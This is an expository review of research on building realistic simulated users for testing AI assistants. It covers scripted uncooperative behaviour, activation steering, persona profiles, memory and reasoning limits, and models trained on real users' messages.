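A program can decide when the user misbehaves, instead of leaving this to the model's idea of an impatient person. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, scripted four kinds of uncooperative behaviour:

- **Impossible requests:** before the conversation, a language model adds three requests to the user's goal that the assistant has no tool for, such as a window seat when the train-booking tool can't choose seats.
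- **Going off topic:** the program picks a random persona from a public collection, and a model adds a question or remark about that person's interests. If the assistant ignores it, the user complains.
- **Impatience:** the user may lose their temper when the assistant reports a failure, or when it has all the information it needs but hasn't finished. Each such event makes an outburst more likely, and after the first one the user stays cynical.
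- **Incomplete messages:** the program shortens a message to something like "Book train, 2", imitating real users, or cuts it off at a random point, as in "I want to res".

A separate component tracks which facts the user has told the assistant. If a fact is lost because a message was cut off, the component marks it as unsent and the user supplies it later. The researchers also reran any conversation in which the user never conveyed part of their goal, so missing information can't explain an assistant's failure.

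Five assistants attempted 89 booking tasks and 157 τ-bench tasks. Averaged over the assistants and both sets of tasks, success was 29% lower with off-topic users than with cooperative ones, 18% lower with incomplete messages, 12% lower with impossible requests and 11% lower with impatience. The best assistant, GPT-4.1-mini, lost much less. Its success on the booking tasks fell from 92.7% to between 88.2% and 90.7%, and on τ-bench impatience made almost no difference (45.1% against 45.5%).

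Some of the damage comes from a limit of 30 steps per conversation. Every reply uses a step, so an assistant that chats with a talkative user or keeps apologising to an angry one has fewer left for the task. An assistant without that limit might cope better.

Scripting the behaviours had more effect than describing them in a prompt. When users combined two behaviours on the booking tasks, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded 80.9% of the time on average with scripted users and 88.3% with prompted ones. Nine annotators also found the scripted users more realistic in about 70% of comparisons.

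However, Shim and colleagues guarantee that the user eventually conveys the whole goal, so their users can't make lasting mistakes. For example, a user who mistakenly sends half a message always corrects the mistake, and one who asks for an impossible window seat never ends up booking the wrong train.

### Steering the model's activations

He, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents*, leave the prompt alone and change the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes text. For each trait they use four pairs of replies, where both replies in a pair answer the same message but one is, say, more impatient. They average the activations over each reply, giving $a_i^{+}$ for the impatient reply and $a_i^{-}$ for the other, and then average the differences:

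$$v = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\left(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}\right)$$

Most of what the two replies have in common cancels out, so $v$ should mainly represent impatience. While the model writes as the user, the program adds $\alpha v$ to its activations, and a larger $\alpha$ makes the user more impatient. The researchers also used this method for confusion, scepticism and incoherence.

Their most useful finding is that traits set by ordinary prompts usually fade during a conversation. Annotators compared the first four and last four user messages of each ten-turn conversation, and found that a prompted trait had faded in 94.3% of conversations. With steering, the trait stayed level in 24.8% and grew stronger in 52.4%. Prompting also worked badly for combinations of traits. Users prompted to be both impatient and incoherent came across as impatient every time but incoherent only 2.5% of the time.

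These results may overstate the advantage of steering. The prompted users ran on GPT-4.1 and the steered ones on Llama 3.1 8B, so some of the difference may come from the models rather than the methods. When He and colleagues repeated the steering with Qwen3-8B, traits faded in 62.6% of conversations.

Steered users lowered some assistants' performance much more than others'. On the shop tasks, GPT-5's success fell by an average of 39.6% across the four traits, while GLM-4.5's fell by 2.1%. No single trait was worst for every assistant.

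The steering strength α affects everything the model writes, so, like sampling temperature, it isn't an error rate. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that for some traits, including assertiveness and neuroticism, steering changed replies to some prompts much more than others. *PERSONA* (2026) found that safety training makes some traits harder to steer. A designer would therefore have to measure which choices a steered "confused" user gets wrong.

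### Profiles taken from real users

Zhu and colleagues copy real people instead of writing traits by hand. They used WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots, to build 7,275 profiles. Each profile contains up to 15 commands, usually with quotations from the person's messages. One command is to use "hmm" or "ahh" to show hesitation, with the example "hmm i think the older people". The quotations show the model how far to take each habit, which should prevent caricature.

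To test the profiles, the researchers took 600 real conversations, worked out what each person had been trying to do, and had GPT-4o pursue the same goal with and without that person's profile. They removed from the profiles any quotations that came from the test conversation. A second copy of GPT-4o then judged whether the real and simulated users matched on five dimensions. The average match rose from 24.2% without the profile to 45.3% with it.

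That average includes technical knowledge, which matched 93% of the time with or without a profile. Across the other four dimensions, the average rose from about 7% to 33%. Personality and mood improved most, to 39.0%, and writing style least, to 26.2%. GPT-4o struggled to write messily even when told to. Full agreement isn't a realistic target, since the same person can write differently from one conversation to the next.

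Language-model judges can also be unreliable. When He and colleagues asked annotators to name the two traits in each blended persona, the annotators got both right for 62.5% of steered users and 37.9% of prompted ones. Claude did so for 21.7% and 70.4%, respectively. The researchers think Claude rewarded the prompted users for using obvious keywords. A language-model judge could similarly decide that a user fits its profile because it repeats a few phrases from it.

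Zhu and colleagues also gave randomly chosen profiles to simulated τ-bench customers, with GPT-4.1 as the assistant. The table shows the percentage-point change in the assistant's success rate from when customers had neither a profile nor mood directions.

| Model playing the customer | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −8.7 | −3.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | −2.0 | +5.7 |
| GPT-5 | −3.3 | −5.6 |
| Llama 3-70b | −10.0 | −6.1 |
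| gpt-oss-20b | +7.3 | −15.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | −2.7 | +3.5 |
| Mean | −3.2 | −3.5 |

The researchers interpret the two averages as realistic friction, but both could be chance. The six models disagree about the direction, and a model's airline result varied over a range of 8.0 points on average when the experiment was repeated with a different random assignment of profiles. The researchers also report that gpt-oss-20b ignores the system message, which contains the profile. This is hard to reconcile with its response to the mood directions, but if it's true, the profiles didn't cause the two largest changes in opposite directions.

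Individual conversations are more informative. In one airline task, the customer wanted to cancel two reservations. When played with a terse profile, the customer told the assistant to cancel the reservations "as listed", and the assistant cancelled four. In another task, the customer was instructed to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling. When played with a hesitant profile, the customer agreed to cancel at the first attempt.

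So a profile that describes how a customer writes can also change what the customer decides. But nobody designed the hesitant customer's mistake or recorded it as one, and τ-bench counts the result as the assistant's failure. We also don't know whether hesitant people really give in sooner, because the profile recorded only how someone wrote, and the model supplied the customer's other behavior.

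### Searching for persona instructions

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* automates persona writing. Its method, Persona Policies, starts with a short program that prompts a language model to invent several people for a task, varying how terse, sceptical, frustrated and ambiguous they are. The program expands each person into a page of acting instructions, which simulated users follow in conversations with an assistant. A language model then critiques the best and worst conversations, and another model call rewrites the program. The search runs for up to 70 rounds and keeps the programs with the best scores.

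Both scores come from 19 features of the user's messages:

- **Communication style (8):** words per message, very short messages, politeness, formality, acknowledgements such as "got it", variation in message length, repetition, and slips into the assistant's role.
- **Disclosure (3):** how much identifying information comes in the first message, how much comes per message, and the length of the first message.
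- **Clarification (5):** uncertain phrases, certain phrases, pushback, requests for an explanation, and other questions.
- **Reactions to errors (3):** emotional words, accusations, and switches to a different approach.

Human-likeness is the average probability of "human" from a classifier trained to separate real users from default simulated ones. The human examples for the customer-service tasks are the 495 conversations that Zhou and colleagues collected. Coverage measures whether the personas span the range of real users. Each conversation is a point with 19 coordinates. If $e$ is the average distance from each human point to the nearest simulated one, plus the average distance from each simulated point to the nearest human one, and $d$ is the average distance between two human points, then

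$$\text{coverage} = \max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{e}{2d}\right)$$

A program that produced ten copies of one believable customer would do well on human-likeness but badly on coverage.

On the shop tasks, with Qwen3-Next playing the customer, the search raised human-likeness from 0.11 to 0.78, compared with 0.95 for real people. Coverage rose from 0.05 to 0.60, compared with 0.61 for real people. The two coverage figures aren't quite comparable, because the human figure comes from groups of three conversations per task and the simulated one from groups of ten, and larger groups have higher coverage. In a blind test of 87 conversations, 16 annotators judged the personas found by the search to be human 80.4% of the time, real people 80.0% and default simulated users 46.5%.

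But none of the 19 features measures whether the user chose well or would choose the same way again. In the one case the researchers break down, three features concerning message length account for about two-thirds of the classifier's decisions. On WildChat tasks, the searched personas scored 0.990 for human-likeness, as high as real people, but their match with people on clarification fell slightly, from 36.7% to 35.2%. A high human-likeness score therefore doesn't guarantee that personas clarify as people do, and still less that they make similar mistakes.

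The researchers also repeated the search using sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of the user's messages as numbers, instead of the 19 features. Human-likeness still reached 0.70, so the gains don't depend on that particular list of features. But like the features, the embeddings describe only what the user wrote.

The prompt rules out some mistakes by instructing the model that the persona affects how the user communicates but not their goal, preferences or private information. One of the resulting personas is a forgetful elderly customer, but the order number is still in the prompt, so the model can give it at any time.

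Searched personas may still be good for training. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of an assistant, one on conversations with default simulated users and the other on a mixture that included searched personas. In 239 chats with 36 people, the first completed 29.5% of tasks and the second 36.4%. The reported 23% gain is relative. The absolute difference is 6.9 percentage points, with a standard error of about six points, so chance could explain it. Two other results are more encouraging. When the assistants were compared within each task, the second had roughly twice the odds of success, and it took unwanted actions in 10.2% of chats, compared with 18.6% for the first.

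Even a firm result wouldn't show that the personas make the errors people make. An assistant that has practised with terse, evasive customers may just be better at asking for missing details. The participants also received facts gradually, along with cards suggesting what to say or feel next, so they had fewer chances to make their own mistakes.

### Whether a persona changes choices

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared models' self-reports in character with their behaviour. They gave 12 models either a neutral prompt or a persona, followed by a personality questionnaire and a behavioural task. Models with an agreeable persona answered moral dilemmas, then received a conflicting opinion from a user and could change their answers. Models with a self-controlled persona played a card game in which turning over more cards increases both the reward and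 the risk.

The researchers then tested how well questionnaire scores and behavior each indicated whether a model had a persona. In one comparison, a one-standard-deviation increase in the questionnaire score for agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had the agreeable persona by about 52, while the same increase in giving way to the user multiplied them by only 1.03. One of the three ways of writing the persona produced a small but detectable increase in giving way. A model can therefore describe itself as very agreeable without being much easier to persuade. The self-controlled persona had no detectable effect on risk-taking.

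*AgentPersonaBench* (2026) supports this with newer models and many more traits. Across 2,460 tasks and 867 traits, it found that you can't tell from a model's conversation whether its actions will fit its persona. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) compared simulated users with set personalities to real participants. The simulations captured personality types fairly well but may have missed how strongly people react to the assistant's behaviour.

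By contrast, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) found in *Consistent but Biased* that personas can change decisions a great deal. They simulated a hospital department in which language models in seven roles discussed 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. They kept the medical evidence the same in every run and changed only the instructions for the deputy and for the chair, who made the decision. The chair chose to operate immediately in 57% of runs without a persona, 93% with an autocratic persona and 2% with an avoidant one.

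Those personas included rules such as deciding quickly, so the chair may have just followed instructions. But when the researchers described only personality traits, without mentioning surgery or tests, the figures were still 77.5% and 15%. This contradicts any general claim that personas change only how models talk. The results may differ from Han and colleagues' because these descriptions fitted the decision more closely. Describing someone as forming a view and then no longer weighing evidence clearly suggests how they would choose between surgery and more tests, while "agreeable" gives little indication of how someone would act in a particular moral dilemma. Bai and colleagues also used newer models, and Han and colleagues tested none that reason before answering.

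### Less noise and more bias

The personas that changed the chair's decisions also made them more consistent across runs. Without a persona, all three runs of a case agreed 50% of the time. With the rules in place, they agreed 85% of the time for the autocratic chair and 90% for the avoidant chair.

A chair who nearly always operates will agree with itself even if it ignores the case. If $p_k$ is the share of runs in which the chair makes decision $k$, three runs drawn at random from those shares all agree with probability

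$$\sum_k p_k^3$$

This comes to 25% for the chair without a persona, 81% for the autocratic chair and 86% for the avoidant one. Most of the extra agreement therefore arises because the personas push nearly every case the same way. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.31 without a persona, 0.20 for the autocratic chair and 0.31 for the avoidant one.

One patient was a 75-year-old man with worsening balance and possible excess fluid in the brain. The chair without a persona reached three different conclusions in three runs. The autocratic chair chose neck surgery every time and never mentioned the fluid. In the published case, doctors operated on his neck, but he kept getting worse over the following year and later needed a shunt to drain the fluid.

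A simulated customer can become biased in the same way. Suppose the designer makes Davis impatient so that she'll make more mistakes, and the model has her accept whichever option the assistant mentions first, the exchange or the return. If the assistant repeats its question word for word, she gives the same answer more reliably than people do, and her error rate depends on the order of the options. Real customers may have this bias too, but the designer would need evidence that impatient people show it, and of how often they do.

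Traits alone also failed to make the autocratic chair leave more medical warning signs unaddressed, the behaviour closest to carelessness. It left 50.1% unaddressed, compared with 50.0% for the chair without a persona, even though its description said it tends to stop weighing further evidence. With explicit rules, the figure was 71.8%. Traits alone didn't make the chair drop its backup plan either. Bai and colleagues suggest that alignment training, which teaches models to behave responsibly, may suppress these lapses. If so, a simulated customer described as careless might write carelessly but still notice every condition in the returns policy.

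When a test depends on user error, it is therefore safer to use the persona only for the wording and let the program's error rule determine the choice. The designer can still link a trait to choices, for example by giving an impatient user a lower β or more weight on the last option mentioned, as long as data from people support the link.

The designer also has to decide whether a trait changes the user's errors or their preferences. An impatient Davis might take the exchange because it will end the conversation five minutes sooner. That choice is a mistake only if the five minutes are worth less than $12.40 to her. If they're worth more, the program should include the value of her time in her utility.

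## Limiting what the simulated user can remember and work out

Describing a simulated customer as forgetful has little effect if the order number is still in the prompt. With a capacity limit, the program withholds some of the information or calculation the user would need to be right, such as that number, and the model responds as well as it can with what remains. Errors arise from whatever is missing, as in Herbert Simon's account of bounded rationality, and the designer doesn't set an error rate.

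### Asking a capable model to be wrong

The simpler approach is to ask the model to behave less rationally. In an early test, Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 play people in four simple decision scenarios and trained small decision programs on its answers (*LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*). GPT-4 took one candy immediately when playing a two-year-old but waited for two when playing a five-year-old. After losing a $5 bet, it always accepted a double-or-nothing bet with a 40% chance of winning, but after winning the first bet, it accepted a second one with a 60% chance only half the time. People also tend to take risks to recover a loss and avoid them when ahead.

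The evidence was thin, with ten answers per condition and only a loose comparison with published findings. In one game, a player is offered a share of $10, and if they reject it, both players get nothing. The program trained on GPT-4's answers accepted $2. Coletta and colleagues call this consistent with human studies, although those studies found that people often reject offers below $3. GPT-4's training data also probably included descriptions of the candy and $10 scenarios, which come from famous experiments.

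Most of these prompts gave the model a different preference, such as impatience or a dislike of unfair offers. A model can adopt a preference and still use everything it knows, but to play someone less able, it has to ignore answers it already has. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested this with 21 models on medical, English and SAT questions. Telling a model to answer as a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the medical questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 96.1% normally and 96.6% as a weak student.

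### Norwegian pupils and simulated fifth-graders

The largest test of a capacity limit is in Balog and Bakken's *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026). They used 71,789 answers that 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 gave to 750 questions about 156 short texts. The questions were true-or-false, multiple choice, or checkboxes, where a pupil had to tick exactly the right set of boxes.

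The researchers split the data by school class into two halves. They compared the simulators with the first half and used the second to show how closely one group of real pupils resembles another. Each simulated pupil answered the same questions as one of the 1,198 real pupils in the first half.

The basic prompt was to answer as a typical 10- to 11-year-old, with a note that the pupil may not always be right. Six models scored between 95.6% and 98.5%, while the real pupils scored 68.7%. The most capable models' scores were the furthest from the pupils' score. Translating the prompt into Norwegian made almost no difference for the two models tested.

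Balog and Bakken then split each answer into two stages:

1. The model reads the text and writes down a limited number of separate facts, without answering anything.
2. The program removes the text. The model receives a question and its saved facts, and must answer from those alone.

The model used two reading strategies. In single-pass reading, it gets only the text, saves up to four facts that seem likely to be useful, and then answers every question from them. In targeted scanning, it gets the question first and saves up to two facts that seem relevant, as a pupil might when searching the page for an answer.

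The limit of four comes from the psychologist Nelson Cowan, who estimated that adults can hold about four chunks in working memory. A chunk is a group of details remembered as one unit. Children of this age hold four or fewer. For targeted scanning, Balog and Bakken wanted a narrower focus of attention, and chose a limit of two because some questions require combining facts from two places in the text.

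Single-pass reading brought all six models to within 3 to 13 percentage points of the pupils' average. Targeted scanning helped much less. The models still scored about 91% to 97%, probably because a model that has seen the question can usually find the one or two facts that answer it.

### What the control experiments show

Any change that makes a model worse could lower its score, so Balog and Bakken ran three controls on Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite. The first used a prompt describing a below-average reader who gets about two-thirds of questions right. The second randomly changed the basic simulator's correct answers to wrong ones until the average score matched the pupils'. In the third, the model saved 12 facts and the program kept four at random.

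The table gives the Llama result first and the Gemini result second. The gap is the difference in average score, where scores run from 0 to 1. Score divergence (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) compares the distributions of individual pupils' scores, and is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The two correlations measure whether the questions that are hard for real pupils are also hard for simulated ones. Pearson uses the success rate on each question, and Spearman uses only the questions' order of difficulty.

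| Simulated pupils | Gap | Score divergence | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 0.279 / 0.285 | 0.679 / 0.713 | 0.241 / 0.290 | 0.179 / 0.220 |
| Told to be weak | 0.277 / 0.073 | 0.661 / 0.106 | 0.220 / 0.340 | 0.210 / 0.320 |
| Answers flipped at random | 0.001 / 0.001 | 0.102 / 0.093 | 0.216 / 0.266 | 0.065 / 0.090 |
| Four facts kept at random | 0.004 / 0.030 | 0.084 / 0.100 | 0.304 / 0.316 | 0.266 / 0.260 |
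| Single-pass reading | 0.037 / 0.031 | 0.093 / 0.086 | 0.301 / 0.304 | 0.297 / 0.295 |
| Targeted scanning | 0.238 / 0.238 | 0.475 / 0.470 | 0.455 / 0.454 | 0.304 / 0.298 |

For comparison, the other half of the real pupils had a gap of 0.026, a divergence of 0.006, and correlations of 0.895 and 0.845.

Random flipping matched the average almost exactly, as it was designed to, but the Spearman correlation fell almost to zero. Balog and Bakken conclude that a simulator can have the right error rate but make its errors on the wrong questions. The same problem affects any simulated user with a uniform error rate.

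They also write in their summary that flipping fails to reproduce the pupils' score distribution. By their own measure, though, it came close to single-pass reading. With Llama, the divergence was 0.102 for flipping and 0.093 for single-pass reading, both far above the 0.006 between real groups. This is probably because every simulated pupil has the same prompt and limit, so their scores differ only through chance and the texts they read, while real children also differ in how well they read.

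Flipping didn't remove all information about difficulty either, since the Pearson correlation stayed above 0.2. For Llama, the program flipped about 29% of correct answers, which multiplies the expected success rate on every question by 0.71. Multiplying all the rates by the same number doesn't change a Pearson correlation, so flipping mostly preserves what the basic simulator got right about difficulty.

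The Spearman correlation probably fell because the basic simulator answers most questions correctly nearly every time. After flipping, those questions all have an expected success rate of about 71%. But each question has only about 48 simulated answers on average, so chance spreads the observed rates over roughly 58% to 84% and puts those questions in almost random order.

The comparison with random guessing raises the most doubt about the capacity limit. Guessing had a Pearson correlation of 0.409 with the pupils' success rates, higher than any of the six models achieved with single-pass reading. Its Spearman correlation was 0.319, and the two strategies exceeded that in only two of 12 cases.

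A guesser can't know which texts are confusing, so the correlation probably comes from the question formats. Guessing gets half of the true-or-false questions right, a third of the multiple-choice questions with three options, and about one in 16 questions with four checkboxes. The pupils also did much worse on checkbox questions, often getting about 20% right, compared with 70% to 80% on the other formats. A simulator can therefore appear to match human difficulty just by doing badly on checkboxes. Calculating the correlation separately for each format would remove most of this effect.

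The instruction to be weak also worked better on Gemini than the summary suggests. Gemini's average fell to within 0.073 of the pupils', and its Spearman correlation of 0.320 was higher than with either reading strategy, though the instruction did not work on Llama. A designer who tested only Gemini might reasonably prefer the prompt because it is simpler, but the capacity limit works on all six models without giving them a target score.

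Keeping four facts at random worked about as well as letting the model choose them. This suggests that the number of facts matters more than which ones the model chooses, although the model had already listed all 12 as important. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the model selects facts as a child does. Balog and Bakken acknowledge that a child may keep an irrelevant detail, miss the main point or remember something wrongly, whereas the model saves accurate summaries of important facts.

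The model can also use knowledge from outside the text. One question is what colour of underwear to wear in Brazil on New Year's Eve to wish for love. A model that saved nothing about Brazil might still answer correctly, but few Norwegian ten-year-olds would know the custom.

In these tests, withholding information produced a more realistic average and spread of scores than the basic prompt, and preserved more of the order of difficulty than random flipping. But the results don't show that the simulated pupils fail on the same questions as real ones. The strongest evidence for that comes from targeted scanning, whose Pearson correlation beat guessing for four of the six models. On the 82 questions that require interpretation or reflection, its correlation reached 0.556 with Llama and 0.594 with Gemini, though Balog and Bakken give no guessing result for those questions alone. However, simulated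 pupils who use targeted scanning answer correctly far too often, so neither strategy matches real pupils on both how many questions they get wrong and which ones.

### A memory with four slots

*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea on ten memory tasks, with 50 people and nine models. In one task, people saw a list of digits one at a time and had to repeat it. They repeated 6.88 digits on average, while every model could repeat 20. Reminding the models that people have limited memory usually changed little.

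Examples of real people's answers helped GPT-5.4 imitate people on the same task. But examples from a word-recognition task didn't help it imitate people on a digit task, and digit examples didn't help with word recognition, although both tasks use working memory. The model seems to have copied how people fail at a particular task without picking up a general memory limit.

The researchers then gave the models a memory with four slots, also based on Cowan's estimate. A model could write a short summary in each slot and later had to answer from those summaries alone. This limit brought the distribution of scores closer to people's than prompting did, especially on tasks that test working memory. The benefit was less consistent for questions about longer passages.

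The models' mistakes still looked different from people's. When people got one digit wrong, they also got the next one wrong 71.2% of the time. The figure was 56.1% for models reminded about limited memory and 94.1% for models with four slots. The reminded models often repeated the whole list with one or two digits changed, as if the errors were deliberate. The models with four slots tended to stop early, so every digit after that point was wrong. Comparing only the longest list each model could repeat would miss this difference.

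Wang and colleagues also tested whether limited memory makes a simulated student more useful. They wrote four versions of each of ten biographies, for example with harder vocabulary or irrelevant details, and had 100 people read one version and answer questions from memory. Llama 3 8B with four memory slots correctly predicted which of two texts people would remember better in about 65% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. This was the model's best result under any condition, but limiting memory did not consistently improve predictions across models.

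### Weaker models as pupils

Another way to withhold knowledge is to use a model that doesn't have it. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, had ten open models answer 631 mathematics questions from a national assessment of American pupils. For each question, a model played a class of 300 pupils at four levels of ability. The researchers compared the simulated class's success rate on each question with that of real pupils. They report that models that are weaker at mathematics simulate pupils better.

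The relationship is less regular than that. The table shows each model's own accuracy and the Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates.

| Model | Own accuracy | Grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 56% | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-27b | 74% | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-3-12b | 78% | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3-8b | 81% | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
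| Gemma-3-27b | 83% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 92% | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-4b | 93% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The weakest model is only an average simulator, and Llama-3-8b is the worst even though it is weaker than Gemma-3-27b, one of the best. Within the Gemma 3 family, the two larger and more accurate models did better than the smallest. Model family therefore seems to matter at least as much as ability. A model can also show confusion in its explanation without the confusion affecting its answer. In one example, Llama-3-8b wrote faulty reasoning for a weak pupil, including that two times five times eight is 40, and still chose the right answer.

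These correlations also don't show whether simulated classes make as many mistakes as real ones. A simulated class that scored exactly 20 points higher than real pupils on every question would still correlate perfectly with them. Acquaye and colleagues found that the most common wrong answer often differed between simulated and real pupils.

Li and colleagues treated their 21 models as a class of students and estimated each question's difficulty from which models got it wrong. These estimates correlated only weakly with human difficulty, with rank correlations from 0.13 on the medical questions to 0.39 on SAT mathematics. Of the medical questions in the hardest third for people, 70.4% were answered correctly by more than 90% of the models. So the gaps in a model's knowledge can differ from those in a person's, and a designer who chooses a weaker model has little control over which gaps it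 has.

### Limits on how far the user thinks ahead

People also make mistakes when they have all the facts but don't work through the consequences. Someone might be choosing between a $60 printer that uses $40 of ink a year and a $100 printer that uses $15. Over three years, the first costs $180 and the second $145. A user who considers only today's price will choose the first printer every time and lose $35. If the assistant shows the three-year totals, the user will choose the second.

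Boltzmann choice, where mistakes depend on the gap in value, can't reproduce this change. The gap is $35 whether or not the assistant shows the totals, so the error rate stays the same. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, made this objection and proposed an alternative. They give a simulated decision-maker an inference budget, which is the number of steps it can spend looking for a good option. If $p(k)$ is the probability that the user has a budget of $k$ steps, and $P_k(a)$ is the probability of choosing option $a$ after $k$ steps, then

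$$P(a) = \sum_k p(k)\,P_k(a)$$

The method needs a search procedure that can stop at any point and return its best answer so far. For the printer, the first step could cover the purchase price, and each later step could add a year of ink. The second printer is cheaper only once two years of ink are counted, so a user with one or two steps chooses wrongly and a user with three chooses correctly. As with the other error rules, the program should make the choice, because the language model might add up the ink costs itself.

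Jacob and colleagues tested the idea on three tasks. In one, programs that looked ahead 1 to 20 steps tried to reach a maze exit. The budget model predicted 44% of their moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. However, the researchers had generated the moves with their own budget model, so the result shows only that the method can recover a budget when its assumptions are true.

With real people, the improvement in prediction was small or absent. In one game, a person describes a colour so that another can pick it out. When both models took the players' skill into account, the budget model identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time and the Boltzmann model 83.9%. When they took the difficulty of the colours into account instead, the Boltzmann model did slightly better. In chess, the budget model predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% for a method that varies how much players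 rely on their first impression of a move.

The estimated budgets were more informative than these predictions. They were larger for stronger chess players, for players facing stronger opponents, and in games that allowed more time. A designer could therefore give a hurried user a smaller budget and expect errors mainly on choices that take a long time to work out. The colour and chess studies didn't test whether people make the same errors.

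A user can also see the consequences clearly but give too little weight to the future. Coletta and colleagues described a student who must write a report on one of four days and miss that evening's film. The films get better each day, so the loss from missing one is 1, 2, 4 or 7, depending on the day. A standard model of procrastination, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, multiplies every future loss by a factor $b$ below 1 but counts today's loss in full.

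With $b = 0.4$ and no other discounting, writing today costs 1 and writing tomorrow appears to cost 0.8, so the student decides to write tomorrow. The next day, the costs are 2 and 1.6, and the student delays again. The student writes the report on the last day, at a cost of 7. A simulated user with this rule would sincerely promise to do something tomorrow and then not do it. An assistant that asked about the plan would get a clear answer each day, but that answer would poorly predict what the user does.

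### Choosing a limit before seeing the result

If a designer adjusts the limit until the simulated users score the same as people, the matching score is no longer evidence that the simulator is realistic, because random flipping can also match the average if the designer picks the right number of flips. If the limit comes from earlier psychology experiments instead, the human scores can still be used to test the simulator.

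Balog and Bakken mostly followed this approach. After setting their limits, they tried others, running each once. For targeted scanning, a limit of one fact gave the best results on both score divergence and Pearson correlation. They kept the limit at two because a pupil limited to one fact couldn't answer questions that require combining information. Reporting the other settings is useful as long as the designer doesn't pick the best-scoring one and present its score as a prediction.

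A memory limit from psychology has to be converted into the simulator's units, because Cowan's chunks are units of human memory and one chunk does not necessarily equal one written fact. In Wang and colleagues' simulator, a slot can hold a free-form summary, so a model could put many details into it. The designer should limit the length of each entry as well as the number of entries.

The result can also depend on the number of questions per text. The Norwegian texts average 4.8 questions each. If four saved facts answered half the questions and the model guessed the rest, it would score about 69%, almost exactly the pupils' average. With 20 questions per text, the same four facts would probably cover a smaller share and the score would fall. Real pupils might not get worse in the same way, so a designer should check that a limit works on texts of different lengths before treating it as a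 property of the reader.

Simulated users also need different limits from one another. People can typically repeat five to nine digits, a range that Wang and colleagues cite. A designer could draw each simulated user's limit from a published distribution like this one and keep it fixed throughout the conversation. This would create lasting differences between users.

Finally, the limit should apply only to what the person would have to remember. A pupil whose text has disappeared depends on memory, but a customer such as Mei Davis can scroll up through the chat or look for the order number in an email. Removing earlier messages from the simulator would make her more forgetful than a real customer, while leaving them all in view would assume that she always rereads them. To make this choice, the designer needs to observe how often customers using a chat window look back, which Cowan's estimate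 doesn't cover.

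## Training the simulator on human behaviour

Error rules, hidden preferences, personas and memory limits all require a designer to decide what should go wrong. With enough records of real conversations, the designer can instead train a language model to write the person's next message as that person did. The model should learn people's omissions, misunderstandings and changes of direction, and the situations in which they happen.

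Researchers have tried three training signals: the words people typed, a judge's verdict on whether a message looks human, and a judge's written criticism.

### Predicting what people typed

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained UserLM-8B on WildChat conversations to write the user's messages, whereas ordinary chat training teaches a model to write the assistant's. They used fine-tuning, which continues an existing model's training on new examples, and started from a version of Llama 3 8B that had not been trained as an assistant.

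For each of 343,951 training conversations, GPT-4o wrote a short summary of what the person wanted, without the details. UserLM receives this summary $z$ and the conversation so far, and learns to predict the person's next message or a marker that ends the conversation. If $u_t$ is the person's message at turn $t$ and $a_t$ is the assistant's reply, training minimises

$$-\sum_t \log P(u_t \mid z, u_1, a_1, \ldots, u_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

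so the model does well when it gives a high probability to what the person really wrote.

The researchers tested UserLM on PRISM, a separate collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Its perplexity was 7.4, which means that it was about as uncertain about each word or word fragment as if it were choosing between seven equally likely ones. The best alternative model they tested scored 20.8. They also ran six tests of behaviour, with human figures for three of them:

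| Test | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in opening messages | 74.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| Words copied from the goal summary | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Ending the conversation when the person did (0–100) | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Rated human by an AI-text detector | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Staying in the user's role | 38.9% | 94.0% | – |
| Keeping to its goal when the assistant suggests another | 71.0% | 94.7% | – |

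Naous and colleagues then had simulated users work through 65 maths and programming tasks with a GPT-4o assistant, ten times each. The assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. They call the lower figure more realistic, but no people attempted these tasks, so there is no human score to compare it with.

Most of the drop came from maths, where the assistant needed every piece of information in the problem. It scored 85% with GPT-4o, which revealed 97.1% of that information, and 46% with UserLM, which revealed 76.5%. On the programming tasks, where the two simulators revealed similar amounts, it scored 70% with GPT-4o and 63% with UserLM. So the assistant probably failed many maths problems because it never received all the numbers. The researchers may have contributed to this by discarding UserLM messages longer than 25 words, which tended to give away the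 whole problem. UserLM also invented extra demands, such as a name for the function, in 43.8% of conversations, compared with 1.1% for GPT-4o.

The training data also can't show which choices were mistakes. GPT-4o inferred each person's goal from the conversation, so if someone asked for the wrong thing, it labelled that as their goal. UserLM can learn how people misspell, omit and repeat things, but it has no separate record of what they would have preferred.

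### Rewarding messages that look human

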